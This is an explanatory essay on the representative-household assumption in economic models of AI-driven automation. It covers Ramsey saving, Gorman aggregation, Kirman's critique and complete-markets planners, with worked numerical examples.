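# Representative-agent utility functions in economic models of AI: what they assume and when they are useful

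## What a representative agent is and why economists use one

A representative agent, also called a representative household, is a single imagined decision-maker whose choices stand for the total choices of all the households in an economic model. Instead of tracking millions of households with different incomes, savings and tastes, the economist models one that earns the whole national income, owns all the capital (the machines, buildings and software that firms use in production) and decides how much to consume and how much to save. Many economic models of artificial intelligence (AI) use a representative household, and its preferences determine much of what economists conclude about growth, risk, interest rates and taxes.

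### The household's preferences

A utility function assigns a number to each level of consumption, with higher numbers for outcomes the household prefers. Economists usually write it u(c), where c is consumption in one period, say a year. They assume that utility rises with consumption but ever more slowly, so that an extra $1,000 matters more to a household living on $10,000 than to one living on $100,000. The standard form is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

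u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ (gamma) measures curvature, meaning how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. One more unit of consumption is worth c^(−γ), so doubling consumption halves the value of a further unit when γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ = 2. γ also determines the household's attitude to risk. Faced with an even chance of consuming 50 or 100, a household with γ = 1 would accept as little as about 71 for certain instead, and a household with γ = 2 would accept as little as about 67. The "constant" in the name means that these amounts scale with the stakes, so if the outcomes were 500 or 1,000, the first household would accept about 707.

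Some modellers add a constant to the utility formula to represent the value of being alive. The constant doesn't affect how much a household saves, but it matters a great deal when death or extinction is a possible outcome. Without it, when γ is above 1, the formula gives negative utility at every level of consumption, so a household that assigns zero utility to death would prefer death to any life.

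Households also care about when they consume. Economists represent this with discounting. They multiply utility t years ahead by β^t, where β is slightly below 1, and add up the years. They often write β as 1/(1+ρ), where ρ (rho) is the rate of impatience. If ρ is 1% a year, utility next year counts for about 1% less than the same utility today. A constant discount rate is convenient because a plan that looks best today still looks best when the household reconsiders it ten years later. The sum usually runs over an infinite future, as though the household were a family line that cared about its descendants.

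### Saving and the Ramsey rule

In Robert Solow's growth model, households save a fixed share of their income rather than choosing how much to save. The model that most economists now treat as standard is named after Frank Ramsey, or after David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans. Acemoglu (2016), in his MIT lectures *14.452 Economic Growth*, presents it as Solow's model except that the modeller specifies what households want and derives their saving from that. Economists can then ask what would make people save more or less, and whether the economy saves too much or too little, judged by the household's own preferences. Neither question has an answer when the saving rate is fixed.

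The household's choice leads to a short equation that links interest rates to growth. Suppose the household saves one more unit this year at interest rate r. It gives up the value of one unit now and gets 1 + r units next year, which it discounts by β. If the household has already chosen its best plan, the loss and the gain must be equal, since otherwise it would save a little more or a little less. With CRRA utility and consumption growing at rate g, this gives

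c^(−γ) = β(1+r)[(1+g)c]^(−γ), hence (1+r) = (1+ρ)(1+g)^γ, or approximately r = ρ + γg.

This is the Ramsey rule. A household needs a reward for saving because it is impatient (the ρ term) and because it expects to be richer later, when an extra unit of consumption will be worth less to it (the γg term). With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, consumption growth of 2% a year goes with an interest rate of 5%, and growth of 4% with a rate of 9%. The derivation leaves out risk and assumes the household can borrow and lend freely at the rate r.

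Economists often solve such a model by imagining a social planner, a decision-maker who chooses the whole economy's saving and production to maximise a stated measure of welfare. In the simplest case, the planner's choice matches the market outcome. Acemoglu proves in the lectures that, under fairly weak conditions, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. When there is only one household, the Pareto optimal outcome is the best one for that household, so the modeller can solve one maximisation problem instead of searching for all the prices. The planner's choice and the market outcome differ when private decisions cause harm that market prices don't reflect, as when a firm's product endangers people who never bought it. Economists can then use the size of the difference to argue for policy.

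### Machines and tasks

The household side of a model says who wants what. For AI, the production side usually comes from the task model, in which output requires many separate tasks and automation moves tasks from workers to machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of a process that began with the spinning jenny, and start from a version that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. A worker can do any task. Once a task is automated, a unit of capital can do it instead. If the economy divides its capital K and its labour L sensibly among the tasks, output is

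Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where A is the general level of productivity and α reflects the share and importance of the automated tasks. In a competitive economy α is also the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, which leaves 1 − α as the labour share. Long-run growth of output per worker is the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α. So if A grows by 1% a year, raising α from one third to one half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%, and the labour share drops from two thirds to one half.

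Whether wages rise depends on how much output rises. In this example, each worker's pay goes from two thirds of output per worker to one half, so wages rise only if output per worker increases by more than a third.

Aghion and his co-authors stress that Zeira's version predicts rising growth and a rising capital share as automation spreads, whereas both stayed roughly constant over most of the twentieth century. To account for this, they assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Automated tasks then become cheap and take a shrinking share of spending, while essential tasks that are hard to improve limit growth. Under some conditions, the capital share stays well below 100% even when nearly everything is automated.

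In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) works out what happens when workers differ in skill. Automation has a displacement effect, because workers lose tasks, and a productivity effect, because those tasks now cost less and output grows. A group's real wage can fall only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost savings are small. The literature calls technologies with small cost savings "so-so" automation. If capital is in elastic supply and markets are competitive, the average wage across groups rises regardless, even if some groups lose a lot. The evidence Restrepo surveys is consistent with displacement within industries. In a study of American manufacturing that he wrote with Acemoglu, when an industry went from no robots to ten per thousand workers, its value added rose by 12.5%, its employment fell by 6.25% and its labour share fell by five percentage points.

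A representative household earns all the economy's wages and all the return on capital. When automation shifts a dollar from wages to capital income, the household's total income and decisions do not change.

### Three claims that one utility function can carry

An economist who writes down a single household may mean any of three things by it, and papers do not always make clear which.

The first claim is that all households have identical resources and tastes. This is a coherent simplification, though nobody believes it of a real economy, and if it were true, the other two claims would follow. The second claim, about behaviour, is that households differ but their total consumption and saving are what a single household would choose under one budget. Acemoglu calls this a "positive" representative household. The third claim, about value, is that the representative household's utility measures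 how well off society is, so anything that raises it is an improvement. Acemoglu then calls the household "normative" as well.

The second claim can hold without the third. Suppose two households have log utility, discount the future equally and can borrow and lend freely. Each spends the same fixed fraction of its wealth every year, including the value of its future earnings. Their combined spending therefore depends only on their combined wealth, and a representative household with log utility and all the wealth would spend exactly as much. Now suppose the first household consumes 90 and the second 10, and a new technology changes these figures to 108 and 2. Total consumption has risen from 100 to 110, so the representative household is better off, but the second household has lost four fifths of its consumption. The sum of the two households' log utilities has also fallen, because it equals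 the log of the product of their consumption, which dropped from 900 to 216.

An income of 110 is enough to make both households better off if the winner compensates the loser. Economists can prove something close to this when preferences satisfy a condition due to W. M. Gorman, under which rich and poor households spend an extra dollar in the same way. An allocation that maximises the representative household's utility is then Pareto optimal, but the theorem does not establish whether anyone pays the compensation. When the condition fails, the representative can prefer one situation while every household it stands for prefers the other. Kirman (1992) reports an example in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*

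In practice, modellers tend to slide from the second claim to the third. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers specify one agent's preferences, derive from them how the economy reacts to a policy, and then use the same preferences to judge inefficiency and welfare. Jackson and Yariv add that researchers are generally careful not to say the result is valid for a mixed population, though they implicitly hope it is.

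### From Edgeworth to Lucas

The idea predates the models that made it famous and began in a more modest form. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth, discussing another economist's account of two dealers who trade with each other, called each dealer a "representative particular", with a class of competitors presupposed in the background. Edgeworth at least had two agents, as Kirman remarks, whereas a modern macroeconomic model commonly has only one and therefore no trade between agents.

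Marshall introduced a representative firm in *Principles of Economics* (1890). He compared the businesses in an industry to the trees of a forest, some growing and some decaying at any moment. To state the normal cost of producing a given total output, he chose a firm with a fairly long life, fair success and normal ability, rather than a struggling newcomer or a business with exceptional luck and talent behind it. The representative firm was his way of dealing with differences between firms, and he used it for little beyond an industry's supply curve. Critics still objected that it ignored important differences and could not account for growth. According to Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, they drove the representative agent out of economics for a time.

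In 1928, Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, which is a planner's question. Few economists took it up until the 1960s, when growth theorists had the mathematics to develop it. Macroeconomists later reinterpreted the same equations as the behaviour of a household in a market economy. The model now used to describe how much people save was thus originally about how much they should save, which may be one reason why claims about behaviour and value are so easily confused.

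The single household became standard practice because of an argument about policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticized how economists used the large forecasting models of the day. These models consisted of equations for consumption, investment, wages and so on, with coefficients estimated from past data. To assess a new policy, economists changed the policy variables and kept the coefficients. Lucas objected that the coefficients reflect people's decisions, and people's best decisions depend on the policies they expect, so a change of policy will change the coefficients. One of his examples is an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. Households know that their long-run income has hardly changed and go on spending much as before, so the share of disposable income they spend rises immediately, and a forecast based on the old share is wrong.

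Economists responded by giving macroeconomics "microfoundations", deriving aggregate behaviour from the goals and constraints of individuals, which they hoped would not change when policy did. Lucas's argument does not require that there be only one individual. Kirman's explanation for assuming just one is that economists already trusted their model of the individual and wanted economies with a single, stable equilibrium, so that they could compare the economy before and after a policy change. A textbook individual's demand has properties that guarantee such an equilibrium, but the sum of many individuals' demands generally lacks them. Assuming that the economy behaves as one person avoids this problem. Economists built models of business cycles and capital taxation on this assumption in the 1980s and later carried it over to models of AI.

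Lucas's argument applies to AI. If AI raised growth far above anything in the data, or threatened most people's wages, there would be little reason to expect households to keep saving the same share of their income. A modeller who wants to predict what they would do instead needs some account of their preferences. Some economists working on AI don't try to predict this. Aghion and his co-authors, for example, assume a constant investment rate throughout their chapter, as Solow did, so they don't need a utility function.

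### The case for a single household, and the alternatives

The first advantage is that two numbers, ρ and γ, fully describe the household's preferences between consumption now and later, and a reader who doubts their values can substitute others. In a model with many households, the modeller must also specify the distribution of wealth and skills, the risks households face and how far they can insure against them. No data exist on any of this for an economy transformed by advanced AI, so the modeller would be guessing.

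A small model's results are also easier to explain. When a result depends on γ being above 1, one can usually find the line of algebra where this dependence arises. The model is quick to solve as well, since in the simplest case the modeller tracks only the capital stock. If there are many households, saving and interest rates may depend on how wealth is spread among them, and the modeller then has to track the whole distribution from year to year. A one-household result is also a useful benchmark. If a model with unequal households gives a different answer, the difference shows how much inequality or missing insurance contributes.

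Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, defends simple models on similar grounds. He argues that economists build richer models on highly simplified ones, and that the central insights typically survive the added detail. His main example is the Ramsey model. His own model is simple enough to follow at every step. A single firm is the only seller and the only employer. Once automation becomes productive enough, the firm replaces its workers with machines, which raises its profit but lowers total output. If automation keeps improving, output eventually recovers and passes its old level. Yet Barkan also lists representative agents among the standard assumptions he considers ill suited to modelling the effects of AI, and the households in his model live on wages alone and own no part of the firm.

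The simplest alternative to a representative-agent model is the two-group model, which has one household for workers, who live mainly on wages, and another for the owners of capital. A heterogeneous-agent model includes many households that differ in income, wealth, skill or preferences, and is solved for the prices at which their plans are compatible. Agent-based simulation departs further from textbook models. A computer simulates many households and firms dealing directly with one another, often by simple rules of thumb, and the modeller observes how the whole economy behaves.

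## When many households' choices add up to one household's choice

A single household can stand in for many if moving income from one of them to another doesn't change total spending on each good. Total demand then depends only on prices and total income, which economists call exact aggregation. In 1953 Gorman worked out which preferences have this property. His condition matters for models of AI because automation may move a lot of income from one group of people to another.

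### Gorman's condition

An indirect utility function gives the highest utility a household can reach at prices p with income m. Gorman's condition is that household i's indirect utility has the form

v_i(p, m_i) = a_i(p) + b(p) m_i.

The term a_i(p) may differ between households, so tastes can differ to some extent, but b(p) is the same for everyone.

To see what this implies for spending, suppose the price of bread rises by a cent. A household that buys 200 loaves needs about 200 cents more to live as well as before. Its demand for bread is therefore the utility it loses from the price rise, divided by the utility it would get from one more cent. Economists call this Roy's identity. Applied to Gorman's form, with a prime for the derivative with respect to the price of the good in question, it gives

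x_i = −a_i′(p)/b(p) − [b′(p)/b(p)] m_i, or more briefly x_i = A_i(p) + B(p) m_i.

B(p) is how much more of the good a household buys when its income rises by one unit, and it is the same for every household at every income. Summing demand over all households gives X = ΣA_i(p) + B(p)M, where M is total income, so at given prices total demand depends on total income but not on how it is divided among households.

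The converse also holds. When a dollar moves from one household to another, total demand stays the same only if the second household buys exactly what the first gives up. For this to hold for every pair of households and every starting distribution, all households must spend an extra dollar in the same way, whatever their income. On a graph of purchases against income, their lines must be straight and parallel. Koulovatianos (2005), in *Preferences and the Dynamic Representative Consumer*, summarises Gorman's result as an "if and only if" of this kind.

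Two kinds of preferences meet the condition. Households may have identical homothetic tastes, which means that they all spend the same share of income on a given good, however rich they are. Or each household may first have to buy a fixed minimum of certain goods, which can vary between households, and then divide its remaining income in the same proportions as every other household. Every household must also buy a positive amount of every good, according to lecture notes from Helsinki GSE, a graduate school of economics. A household too poor to afford its minimum doesn't fit the formula.

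### A shift of income from workers to owners

Suppose total income is 100 and automation changes the split between workers and capital owners from 60/40 to 45/55, with prices unchanged. The table shows total purchases of one good under two assumptions about how each group spends its income m.

| Workers' and owners' income | Each group buys 5 + 0.2m | Workers spend 80% of income on the good, owners 40% |
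|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 17 + 13 = 30 | 48 + 16 = 64 |
| 45 and 55 | 14 + 16 = 30 | 36 + 22 = 58 |

When each group buys 5 + 0.2m, shifting 15 units of income from workers to owners cuts workers' purchases by 3 and raises owners' purchases by 3, so the total doesn't change. When the groups spend different fractions of their income, the same shift lowers total spending by 6, or 0.4 per unit shifted. No representative household could reproduce this, because it would have to spend 64 in one row and 58 in the other while having the same income and facing the same prices.

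While the split stayed at 60/40, total spending in this second economy would have matched that of one household that always spends 64% of its income. If total income had grown from 100 to 150, for example, spending would have grown from 64 to 96. Kirman lists this as a separate case of exact aggregation, in which households may have different homothetic tastes so long as their relative incomes are fixed and don't depend on prices. The labour share was roughly constant over most of the twentieth century, so it would have been hard to tell the two-group economy from the 64% household using data from that period, because their spending differs only when the split changes.

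### The version for saving

Growth models are mostly about the choice between consuming now and consuming later, and here too there is an exact result. Suppose all households have CRRA utility with the same curvature γ and the same patience β, earn the same return r on their savings, and can borrow freely against future wages. Each of them satisfies the saving condition behind the Ramsey rule, so each household's consumption grows by the same factor every year:

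c_{t+1}/c_t = [β(1+r)]^(1/γ).

A household that is twice as wealthy as its neighbour has the same plan, doubled in every year. Wealth here means lifetime wealth, which includes the value today of all future wages. Since a household's plan has to use up its lifetime wealth and no more, every household consumes the same fraction of it. If r is constant, the fraction is

1 − [β(1+r)]^(1/γ)/(1+r).

With log utility (γ = 1), every household consumes a fraction 1 − β of its lifetime wealth this year. If β is 0.96, two households with a combined lifetime wealth of 1,000 consume 40, whether the wealth is split 600/400 or 450/550. With γ = 2 and an interest rate of 5%, the fraction is about 4.4% instead of 4%, but it is still the same for everyone. Total consumption doesn't depend on the split, so neither does the output left to add to the capital stock. Next year's capital, wages and interest rate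 are therefore the same under either split. The same reasoning applies to each later year, so total capital never depends on who owns it.

Chatterjee (1994), in *Transitional Dynamics and the Distribution of Wealth in a Neoclassical Growth-Model*, used a wider family of preferences, in which households may also need a minimum level of consumption. As Maffezzoli (2015) explains in *Heterogeneity under complete markets*, the households own shares in one firm, and each household's consumption is a straight-line function of its wealth, with the same slope and intercept for all. Average consumption is therefore what a household with average wealth would choose, so the modeller can find the path of capital and prices by solving the standard one-household problem and ignoring the distribution of wealth.

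Koulovatianos gives necessary and sufficient conditions for many households' choices to add up to one household's choice when there is no risk. If households are equally patient, the ratio −u′(c)/u″(c), which equals c/γ for CRRA utility, must rise with consumption at the same rate for everyone. So households must share the same γ, but their minimum needs may differ. If some households are more patient than others, only exponential utility works: u(c) = −e^(−c/k), where k is positive and can vary between households. This form is awkward because the value of a little consumption stays finite even for someone consuming nothing, and impatient households may plan to end up consuming nothing.

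Differences in patience complicate aggregation because they make total consumption depend on how wealth is divided among households. For example, suppose two households have log utility. One has β = 0.94 and consumes 6% of its wealth each year, while the other has β = 0.97 and consumes 3%. If the impatient household has 600 and the patient one has 400, they consume 48 in total. If 150 is transferred from the impatient household to the patient one, they consume 43.5.

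### Inequality in a model with a representative household

None of this requires households to be equal. After solving for the totals, the modeller can use each household's own rule to calculate its consumption and saving, and trace its wealth from year to year. With plain CRRA utility, everyone's lifetime wealth grows at the same rate, so the shares never change. The model also doesn't explain where the shares came from. Maffezzoli finds that, in the long run, an economy of N households has 2N + 1 unknowns but only N + 2 equations. Patience and technology determine the long-run capital stock, but any division of its ownership is consistent with that stock, so the division the economy reaches depends on the initial one.

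When households have minimum needs, inequality changes as the economy grows. Suppose two households each need 10 to subsist and consume 20 and 60, which leaves them surpluses of 10 and 50. With log utility over consumption above the minimum, the surpluses grow in proportion. Once they have doubled, the households consume 30 and 110, and the ratio between them has risen from 3 to about 3.7. A single household with a minimum of 20 would still match total consumption exactly, since its surplus doubles from 60 to 120. Wealth also becomes more unequal, because poor households near the minimum cannot cut back much to save, while rich ones can take advantage of the high returns that capital earns early in the growth process. Chatterjee found that the average saving rate rises with wealth in a growing economy of this kind, and that the pattern reverses in a shrinking one.

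Aggregation can be exact even when the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, as they do in Chatterjee's model. That difference is a common argument against representative households, but for the argument to work, the rich would have to save more out of an *extra* dollar than the poor would.

Caselli and Ventura (2000), in *A representative consumer theory of distribution*, developed this approach furthest by including several kinds of differences between households in growth models with a representative consumer. Their 1996 working paper lists differences in initial wealth, skills, and the taste for smoothing consumption over time. They found that assuming a representative consumer places very few restrictions on the distributions one might observe, and that many patterns of income mobility can arise. A model can therefore use one household to represent the totals and still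 account for inequality, though many papers that use one household ignore it.

In these models, the distribution of assets can become more equal while the distribution of lifetime wealth does not. Maffezzoli describes work by Obiols-Homs and Urrutia, who distinguish the two. Poor households depend more on wages, and when the capital stock is growing towards its long-run level, wages grow more slowly than total wealth. To keep their consumption rising as fast as everyone else's, poor households have to build up assets faster. So if asset ownership spread during an AI boom, that wouldn't by itself mean that living standards were converging.

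The approach also gives some bad predictions. Carroll and Young, whose result Maffezzoli also reports, added a progressive income tax. In the long run, each household's after-tax return must equal its rate of impatience, since otherwise it would keep accumulating or running down its assets. If the pre-tax return is 5% and the rate of impatience is 3%, everyone must face a marginal tax rate of 40%. When the marginal rate rises steadily with income, only one income has that rate, so the model predicts that everyone ends up with the same income and that high-wage earners hold little capital, which is nothing like the data. Maffezzoli concludes that models of this type are a poor guide to questions about income and wealth inequality, although they can technically produce answers.

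### The premises under automation

If all the premises of the saving result held, automation could cut the labour share from 60% to 5% without changing total saving, for given paths of output and interest rates.

The assumption that households are equally patient looks doubtful. People differ in how much capital they own partly because some of them, or their parents, saved more. Koulovatianos cites Becker's 1980 result that in an economy without risk where patience differs, the most patient household ends up with practically all the wealth. Real economies haven't gone that far. But if differences in patience partly explain who owns capital, income that moves from wages to capital moves towards patient people, and total saving goes up. A model with one household and a fixed β would then predict too little investment and too high an interest rate.

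The assumption of free borrowing is even harder to defend. A worker who expects AI to make everyone rich in ten years would like to spend some of that money now, and a worker who has lost a job and needs two years to retrain would like to borrow against future wages. Few lenders accept future wages as security, especially when automation has made those wages uncertain. People who want to borrow but can't will spend nearly all of an extra dollar at once, while people with ample savings will spend only a few cents of it in the first year. Total spending then depends on who gets the extra dollar, so Gorman's condition fails.

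Maffezzoli shows how much market structure matters by considering an economy without credit or equity markets, where each household can invest only in its own firm. Poor households earn higher returns because their firms have little capital, and in the long run every household has the same amount of capital. The assumption that all households earn equal returns applies to the version with markets, and it fails if owners of AI capital earn more than ordinary savers.

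When households have minimum needs, Chatterjee's result holds only if each household has enough wealth to cover them, which Maffezzoli states as an assumption about initial wealth. In an economy where machines do most tasks cheaply, a person without capital might not earn enough to meet those needs. The straight line in the formula would then put that person's consumption below the minimum, which the preferences don't allow.

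Equal curvature is perhaps the least troubling assumption, though mainly because few people have strong evidence about how γ differs between workers and owners. The models also have only one consumption good, so it cannot matter whether owners spend their extra income on things machines make or on things people do. In a real economy, that choice would affect wages a lot.

### When Gorman's condition fails

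In the 1970s Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that when Gorman's condition fails, there is no theoretical reason to expect total demand to behave even roughly like the demand of a single sensible person.

Their theorem is about excess demand, the amount of each good a household wants to consume minus the amount it already has. Consider an economy without production, in which a finite number of households trade the goods they start with. If every household has textbook preferences, total excess demand has three properties:

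- It is continuous, so that a tiny change in prices doesn't make it jump.
- The value of total excess demand is zero at any prices, because households spend exactly what they have. Economists call this Walras's law.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling all prices changes nothing.

Debreu proved that total excess demand need not have any properties beyond these three. For any function that has them, and any price floor above zero, however small, there is a set of households whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above the floor. Each household has textbook preferences and starts with a positive amount of every good, and the set needs no more households than there are goods.

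An example with two goods, food and clothing, shows what this allows. Suppose the price of food is measured in units of clothing, and total excess demand for food is positive below a price of 1, negative between 1 and 2, positive between 2 and 3, and negative above 3. There are three equilibria, at 1, 2 and 3, so we cannot tell from theory alone which price will hold. The equilibrium at 2 is also unstable. If the price rises slightly above 2, buyers want more food than there is, which pushes the price up further, towards 3. Now suppose the price is 3 and the government introduces a small tax that slightly lowers demand for food at every price. If excess demand between 2 and 3 was small enough, the tax makes it negative throughout that range, the equilibria at 2 and 3 vanish, and the price falls to somewhere near 1.

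The theorem therefore means that economists can't take for granted three things they rely on when they compare an economy before and after a policy: that the equilibrium is unique, that the economy tends to return to it, and that the new equilibrium is near the old one. An equilibrium still exists and is still Pareto optimal. Kirman discusses a partial repair, which is to assume that after a small change the economy moves to the nearest equilibrium, since equilibria normally lie some distance apart. He thinks this argument is full of pitfalls and notes that macroeconomists seldom use it. He also reports, citing work by Kehoe, that adding production makes matters worse.

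Total demand may also be inconsistent. The group may choose bundle x when it could have had y, and on another occasion choose y when it could have had x. A textbook individual never does this, and a model with a representative household assumes that the group doesn't either.

Making households more alike helps less than one would expect. Mantel showed in 1976 that the theorem still holds if all households have homothetic tastes. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that it also holds if all households have the same tastes and fixed relative incomes, provided those incomes are not all equal. If tastes were both identical and homothetic, they would satisfy Gorman's condition and the theorem would not apply. With only one of those properties, aggregate excess demand can still take almost any form, even if the households are very nearly identical.

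The theorem establishes what can happen, but not how often. Debreu chose his households to produce a given curve, and their preferences are odd. Each household always wants more of one favourite good than it has, whatever the price. Kirman and Koch's result shows that such problems can arise even when households are not wildly different, but it does not imply that multiple equilibria are likely in practice.

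### Kirman's objections

In 1992 Kirman drew on these results to argue that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". He argued that the representative's preferences may conflict with everyone else's, which a later section covers, and he had three other objections.

Kirman first argues that the representative agent lacks formal justification. The theory of individual choice does not imply that a group of people who each maximise utility will act like one such person, and the extra assumptions that guarantee it are, in his view, so special that few economists would find them plausible. This is hard to dispute for an economy with many goods, but somewhat overstated for growth models with one consumption good. In those models, equal γ and equal patience are not absurd as a first guess, and the failures have more to do with borrowing and risk than with differences in taste. Kirman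 adds that a representative-agent model has a unique, stable equilibrium because it assumes a single agent, and that the actual economy may not have one.

Kirman's objection about policy has more direct consequences for AI. If an equilibrium is Pareto optimal, one can always construct a textbook individual who would choose the observed totals at the observed prices, but the fit holds only at that equilibrium. When a policy affects people differently, the individual who fitted before may not fit afterwards. Kirman cites an example by Geweke in which the representative-agent approach gets the effect of production subsidies wrong. He also cites Kupiec and Sharpe's work on margin requirements, which limit how far investors can borrow to buy shares. New requirements bind only some investors, so the representative investor after the change differs from the one before it, and studying how the original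 one would react gives the wrong answer.

In the example of workers and owners, the household's 64% spending share was a weighted average of the two groups' shares, 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40%. With the income split after automation, the same calculation gives 58%. Suppose a modeller fits a household to the automated economy and uses it to study a tax that moves the split back to 60/40. The household's income is the same with or without the tax, so the model predicts that spending will stay at 58% of income, when in fact it would rise to 64%. The household's spending share changes with policy, which is the defect Lucas found in the coefficients of the old forecasting models.

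The one-household model's error equals the income that a policy moves, multiplied by the difference in how the two groups use an extra unit of income. In the example, that is 15 × 0.4 = 6. If owners and workers differed by only 0.05, the error would be 0.75, which most economists could accept. A minor change in tax rates moves little income, so the model might still be accurate enough. Large-scale automation, or a tax meant to undo its effect on the labour share, could move enough income to make the error a serious problem.

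Kirman's remaining objection is that anyone who tests a representative-agent model tests two ideas at once, a theory of how people behave and the claim that one person can stand for all of them. If the model fails the test, it isn't clear which idea is wrong. When Hansen and Singleton rejected a standard relationship between consumption and asset prices in the early 1980s, they may have rejected only the assumption that all consumers together act like one with CRRA utility.

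Another of his cases concerns the theory that people spend according to the income they expect in the long run. American labour income behaves roughly like a random walk, which means that its changes tend to last. If the theory holds for a single consumer, that consumer should adjust spending promptly when income changes. Total consumption was much smoother than this predicts, and a large technical literature tried to explain why a single consumer would behave that way. Clarida instead modelled many people who follow the theory, save for retirement and differ only in age. Their total consumption was about as smooth as in the data. Lippi made a related point with British data. An equation in which total consumption depends on income far into the past can come from adding up many people who each look back one period at most.

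Every test in economics involves extra assumptions, and models with many households need more of them. But the example from Clarida is still worrying for anyone who takes estimates of γ and ρ from past aggregate data and uses them in a model of AI. Those estimates may partly reflect the mix of ages and incomes at the time, and an economy transformed by AI could have a very different mix.

### Dispersion and the "as if" defence

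One reply to the theorem is that differences between households can make total demand better behaved. In *On the "Law of Demand"*, Hildenbrand (1983) assumed that everyone has the same demand function but incomes differ, and that each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below. He proved that market demand then obeys the law of demand. In particular, when the price of one good rises, total purchases of it fall, even if some individuals buy more.

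A price rise can lead an individual to buy more of a good that people buy when they are poor, because the higher price makes that person poorer. Suppose purchases of cheap noodles rise with income up to some point and then fall. Two groups then buy any given quantity, poorer people who would buy more if they had more money and richer people who would buy less. If there are always fewer people at higher incomes, the poorer group is larger. A loss of income therefore reduces total purchases, which adds to the reduction from people switching to other goods when the price rises.

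The weak point of the result is the shape of income distribution it requires. In real countries, the number of people first rises with income and then falls. Kirman regards the result as an important step but calls the required shape unacceptable. Hildenbrand later offered an argument from data that avoids this requirement. Automation might move the distribution further from the required shape. If society divided into a large group living on low wages and a smaller group living on capital, the distribution could have a second hump.

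Grandmont looked at differences in taste instead. He found that if tastes are spread out enough, total demand has a unique and stable equilibrium, even if individuals don't maximise anything, so long as they keep within their budgets. Sales records from the Marseille fish market also suggest that adding up individual demand can produce regularity. Casella, Thoron and Trannoy (2007), in *Alan Kirman*, describe how Härdle and Kirman studied these records and found that individual buyers' demand curves did not in general slope downwards, while the whole market's did.

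Hildenbrand's result only partly justifies a representative household, because total demand slopes downward but still depends on who has the income. *The Law of Demand When Income Is Price Dependent* (Quah 1997), which builds on Grandmont's work, gets closer by showing that enough variety in tastes makes total spending on each good nearly a straight-line function of income. In later work with a co-author, Quah found settings where the line is exactly straight. The average member of each income group then comes close to meeting Gorman's condition, even though no actual person has to meet it. But for a unique and stable equilibrium, the 1997 result also requires tastes to be independent of what people own. Workers own mainly their labour and owners hold capital, so this independence fails if the two groups also differ in patience or in what they like to buy, and automation moves income between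 these same groups. Even when dispersion of tastes works perfectly, it produces only a well-behaved demand curve. Taken to the limit, Grandmont's procedure does yield a single agent whose choices match the economy's, but Kirman remarks that this agent doesn't represent the underlying people in any meaningful way.

The other reply is the "as if" defence. Its proponents accept that the representative household doesn't exist, but say that the economy may behave as if it did, and that a model should be judged by its predictions. Kirman describes a version in which the economy is always close to equilibrium, and trading among real people is movement around the path that one large individual would choose. He objects that this requires the economy to return to the path when something disturbs it, and the theorem shows that such stability doesn't follow from textbook behaviour. If better-informed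 traders bring the economy back, then people differ in what they know, which contradicts the modeller's starting assumption that everyone is the same.

Kirman's objection is logically correct, but economists can still defend one-household models on practical grounds. If such a model has predicted investment well, an economist may reasonably keep using it for investment. Jonathan Heathcote takes roughly this position in the Minneapolis Fed's *We Beg to Differ*. He thinks representative-agent models are fine for some questions, but for distributional effects "those models are off the table right away". AI makes the two kinds of question harder to separate, because a question about total saving or interest rates can become a distributional one if the labour share falls far enough. The practical defence also depends on a record of good predictions under similar conditions, and a model with the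 64% household would have predicted very well until the year the split began to move.

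## Full insurance as a second route to a single utility function

Gorman's condition limits how far households' tastes can differ. Economists can drop most of that limit by assuming complete markets, in which people can insure against every risk in advance. One utility function then describes the economy's total choices even when some households are cautious and others are bold. But the function depends on who is rich, so it changes when wealth moves between people in ways they have not insured against.

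### How insurance markets lead to a planner

In the full-insurance model, a market opens once, before anyone knows how the future will turn out. People trade promises to deliver one unit of consumption in a particular year if a particular event has happened, such as in 2040 if machines do most office work. An office worker can buy promises that pay out in that event and finance them by selling promises that pay out when office wages are high. Each household has a single budget, equal to the market value of its assets and all its future wages.

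Suppose for now that all households discount the future equally and agree on the probabilities. Household i buys more of each promise until the last unit is worth its price:

(probability × discount factor) × u_i′(c_i) = μ_i × price,

where u_i′(c_i) is the value of one more unit of consumption and μ_i is the utility the household would get from one more unit of wealth. Dividing by μ_i leaves the price alone on the right, and the price is the same for everyone. In every event, therefore, u_i′(c_i)/μ_i is equal across households.

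A social planner who maximises a weighted sum of utilities, λ_1u_1 + … + λ_nu_n, moves consumption between households until λ_i u_i′(c_i) is equal for all of them. If each weight λ_i is 1/μ_i, the same condition holds in the market equilibrium, so the planner chooses the market outcome. Takashi Negishi used this equivalence in 1960 to study whether a market equilibrium exists, and Constantinides (1982), in *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation*, applied it to asset pricing.

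The weights reflect initial wealth. An extra unit of wealth is worth less to a rich household, so its μ is low and its weight is high. If two households have the same γ and one consumes three times as much as the other, its weight is three times as large when γ = 1 and nine times as large when γ = 2. The weights are chosen to make the planner reproduce the existing distribution, not to reflect a judgment about who deserves what.

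The planner's problem can now be reduced to one function of total consumption. For any total C, let

U(C) = the largest value of λ_1u_1(c_1) + … + λ_nu_n(c_n) such that c_1 + … + c_n = C.

If two households had log utility and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the planner would give them 0.6C and 0.4C of total consumption C, and U(C) would be log C plus a constant. A single household with utility U that owned everything would accept the same prices as the original households. Because utility adds up over years and events, the planner can divide the total separately in each one, using the same U.

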